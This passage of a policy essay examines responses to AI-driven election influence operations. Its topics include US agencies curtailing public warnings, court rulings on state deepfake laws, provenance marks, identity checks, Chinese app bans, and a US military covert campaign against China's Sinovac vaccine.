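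Just Security replies that the center never recommended censoring a particular source or told Americans what to believe. It points out that the center warned the public about Iranian efforts to hurt Trump, which is hard to reconcile with a plot against him. In October 2024, the center also helped expose Storm-1516's fake video of torn-up ballots in Pennsylvania.

The administration has a point about the laptop, which was genuine. Twitter's chief executive later called blocking the story a mistake. A government that privately warns platforms about foreign propaganda can contribute to the suppression of true news, even if it never asks for anything to be removed. That is a reason to limit or publish officials' contacts with platforms, but a much weaker reason to stop telling the public what the government knows, because a public warning leaves the video online and lets people judge for themselves.

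Because of the change, the agencies planned no more public warnings before the 2026 midterms, and voters learned about the Talarico video from private researchers and journalists, who were about as quick as the government had been with the Pennsylvania video. Local election officials probably lost more than voters did, because they need information that a research company doesn't have. CNN interviewed nearly a dozen election security experts and found that federal channels for warning these officials were at their weakest since 2016 (quoted in Political Wire, *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026). *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also describes weaker cooperation with states and industry.

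Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told Drozdiak, "As the capabilities have ramped up, we have ramped down." The White House answered that it was protecting elections, but the measures it cited (prosecuting election crimes, securing infrastructure and preventing voter fraud) do not address fake videos.

### Deepfake laws in court

Several U.S. states have tried to ban deceptive AI content about elections. Since 2024, federal judges have blocked some of these laws, and Minnesota's law has survived so far for procedural reasons.

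| Law | What it does | What happened in court |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Bans deceptive altered media about candidates, officials or voting equipment around elections | A judge blocked it in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 |
| California AB 2655 | Makes large platforms remove or label such content | The same judge ruled that it conflicts with Section 230, which protects websites from liability for users' posts |
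| Hawaii Act 191 | Bans recklessly distributing deceptive media that could hurt a candidate or change votes, unless it has a disclaimer | A judge struck it down in January 2026 |
| Minnesota's 2023 law | Bans sharing deepfakes meant to influence an election | Still in force in February 2026, when an appeals court refused to block it |

The ruling on AB 2839, *Kohls v. Bonta*, has the most detailed reasoning. Christopher Kohls had made a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. The judge found that the law discriminated in three ways. It singled out speech about elections. It punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not ones that helped. It also let candidates post deceptive material about themselves with a disclaimer, while banning similar posts by people like Kohls.

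A law like that has to pass strict scrutiny, so it must serve a compelling interest in the least restrictive way possible. The judge accepted that honest elections are a compelling interest, and cited fake robocalls in Joe Biden's voice that told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. But he concluded that "California cannot preemptively sterilize political content" (Washington Times, 2025). He objected that the law punished speech only "reasonably likely" to do harm and let almost anyone who received it sue, whereas defamation law requires a person who was actually harmed.

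The Hawaii judge also found that the state's law discriminated based on content and speaker (The Washington Times, 2026). In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) calls that ruling a victory for satire.

These cases are ongoing. California has appealed, and both sides had filed briefs by March 2026, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by the lawyers challenging the law. In Minnesota, the appeals court refused to block the law because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court didn't decide whether the law was constitutional. X is also challenging the Minnesota law, and FindLaw reports that the company's First Amendment claim can continue.

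A narrower law that let only the person in the video sue, and only for proven harm, might survive in court, but it would do little against foreign states. Texas made it a crime in 2019 to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to influence the result. Storm-1516 released the Talarico videos two weeks before the midterms anyway, presumably from somewhere that Texas prosecutors can't reach. Such a law is easier to enforce against Americans who share the video, some of whom believe it.

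### Labels and provenance marks

A provenance mark is a signed record attached to a file that shows which camera or program produced it and how someone edited it, which is more than a simple AI label shows. A California law passed in 2024 requires large AI companies to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems generate. The requirement applies regardless of subject, so it avoids the main problem that led a court to strike down AB 2839, though a company could still object that the law forces it to speak.

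Labels on AI-generated content work best when its creator isn't trying to deceive anyone. An operator who runs an open-weight model can leave out the watermark, and a screenshot usually removes a file's record of its origin. If labels become widespread, viewers may assume that an unlabelled video is real, which could make a good fake more convincing.

Marking authentic material looks more promising. When Storm-1516 put a synthetic voice over a Cleveland station's news broadcast, Lead Stories had to establish that the station had never aired the report. If stations digitally signed their broadcasts, a platform could check a clip automatically and tell viewers that the sound didn't match. That would require stations, camera makers and platforms to adopt the same system, and wouldn't help with a video that a supposed witness filmed at home.

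### Chatbots near elections

Google's and Microsoft's midterm safeguards didn't stop their chatbots from repeating the accusation against Talarico. Jessica Brandt, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that chatbots should tell users when information on a subject is limited or thinly sourced, as many search engines do.

A warning seems like one of the better options. It removes nothing, and a user who reads "only one anonymous account has made this claim" learns something useful. It also works better than a refusal because true and false accusations can start the same way. A chatbot that refused to discuss any new allegation until a newspaper confirmed it would have protected Talarico, but it would also protect a guilty candidate for the last few days of a campaign.

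### Identity checks

AI companies could require every customer to prove who they are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for cloud computing, which would require American providers to verify their foreign customers' identities.

Stricter identity checks would stop some operators. Employees of Iranian propaganda institutions passed Claude's phone verification with foreign numbers, and faking a passport is harder than renting a phone number. But a government can recruit a foreign contractor with a real passport, or stop using hosted models.

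Dissidents would be the least able to get around such a check. A Chinese student who secretly uses ChatGPT has good reason not to upload an identity card, and a whistleblower in the United States may too. Americans have a constitutional right to publish political material anonymously, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1995 in the case of a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets about a school tax. China already requires internet users to register under their real names. A reasonable compromise would be to check only users who behave suspiciously or buy access in bulk, though even that would catch some innocent people.

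### Bans on Chinese AI apps

Texas banned DeepSeek from state-owned devices in January 2025, and other states followed. These bans protect official data from an app that stores users' information in China. A government can decide what its employees install on its devices, and they can still use DeepSeek on their own phones.

A ban for everyone would be much closer to what China does. Supporters could cite the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American market. But the Court relied on the danger to users' data. If Congress banned DeepSeek because of its answers about Taiwan, the case would look more like Lamont, which involved the *Peking Review*.

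Banning a Chinese AI app would also be a poor defence against influence operations. The Chinese operators who posed as Americans were using ChatGPT, and their readers didn't need a Chinese app to see the posts. A ban wouldn't remove the open-weight Chinese models that Americans have already downloaded.

### Uncensored access abroad

The United States can also help people get around their governments' restrictions. The Open Technology Fund, a non-profit funded by the US government, supports VPNs and similar tools for people in censored countries. In March 2025 the Trump administration tried to end its grant, and the fund sued to keep it.

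Chen and Yang's experiment with Beijing students suggests that free VPNs alone would change little. A chatbot useful for homework or programming might give people a reason to connect, but American AI companies refuse to serve China and Russia.

One objection to US funding for tools that get around these limits is that propagandists could use them too, but propagandists already have VPNs. A stronger objection is that a foreign government could punish people for using a tool that Washington paid for.

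### American influence operations

In 2024 Reuters revealed that the US military had run a secret campaign against China's Sinovac Covid vaccine from 2020 into 2021. Reuters found at least 300 fake accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions, and many of the accounts posed as Filipinos. The accounts attacked the quality of Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines when Sinovac's was the first vaccine available in the Philippines. In Central Asia and the Middle East, the campaign told Muslims that Chinese vaccines might contain pork gelatin and so break religious law.

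The U.S. military's campaign against China's vaccine was an influence operation by the same definition that applies to China and Russia. A Pentagon official acknowledged to Reuters that the military had disparaged the vaccine, and the Pentagon said it was responding to Chinese disinformation that blamed the United States for the virus. That may explain the motive, but people who turned down a vaccine because of the campaign's posts could have died, and nobody has measured how many did.

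Reuters didn't describe any use of generative AI in the campaign. An earlier set of pro-American accounts used AI-generated faces as profile pictures, according to a 2022 study by Graphika and Stanford researchers. Meta later linked the accounts on its platforms to people associated with the US military. Most of the accounts' posts got very little response, much like the Chinese ones.

The US military wants better tools for influence operations. In October 2024 The Intercept described a US Special Operations Command wish list that included technology to create convincing online personas, with photographs, video and sound, that social media companies couldn't detect. In 2025 it reported on another document, a request for AI to influence foreign audiences and suppress opposing arguments. These documents are evidence of intent, as the GoLaxy files are for China, but they don't show that anyone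 has used such a system.

### What differs, and what doesn't

The clearest difference between the United States and China is what citizens are allowed to know about their own government's operations. An American can ask any chatbot about the Pentagon's vaccine campaign, read the Reuters investigation and criticise the Pentagon for it, but a student in Chengdu can't safely do the equivalent. American judges have also struck down state limits on AI content, while there is no sign that a Chinese court could overrule the national regulator.

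The United States and China both have different rules for use at home and abroad, but the American rules restrict the government, while China's restrict its citizens. Federal law bars the Pentagon from spending money on propaganda inside the United States without specific authorisation from Congress. Chinese officials run covert campaigns at home as well as abroad. The American rule is imperfect, because a post on X written for readers in Manila can also reach a Filipino family in California.

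The difference is smaller for the foreigners who are targeted. Filipinos had no more say over the Pentagon's fake accounts than Americans have over Russia's. No American court appears to have reviewed the vaccine campaign, and the press exposed it about three years after it ended. Reuters reported that, earlier in 2024, a contractor that had worked on the campaign won a $493 million contract to keep providing covert influence services to the military.
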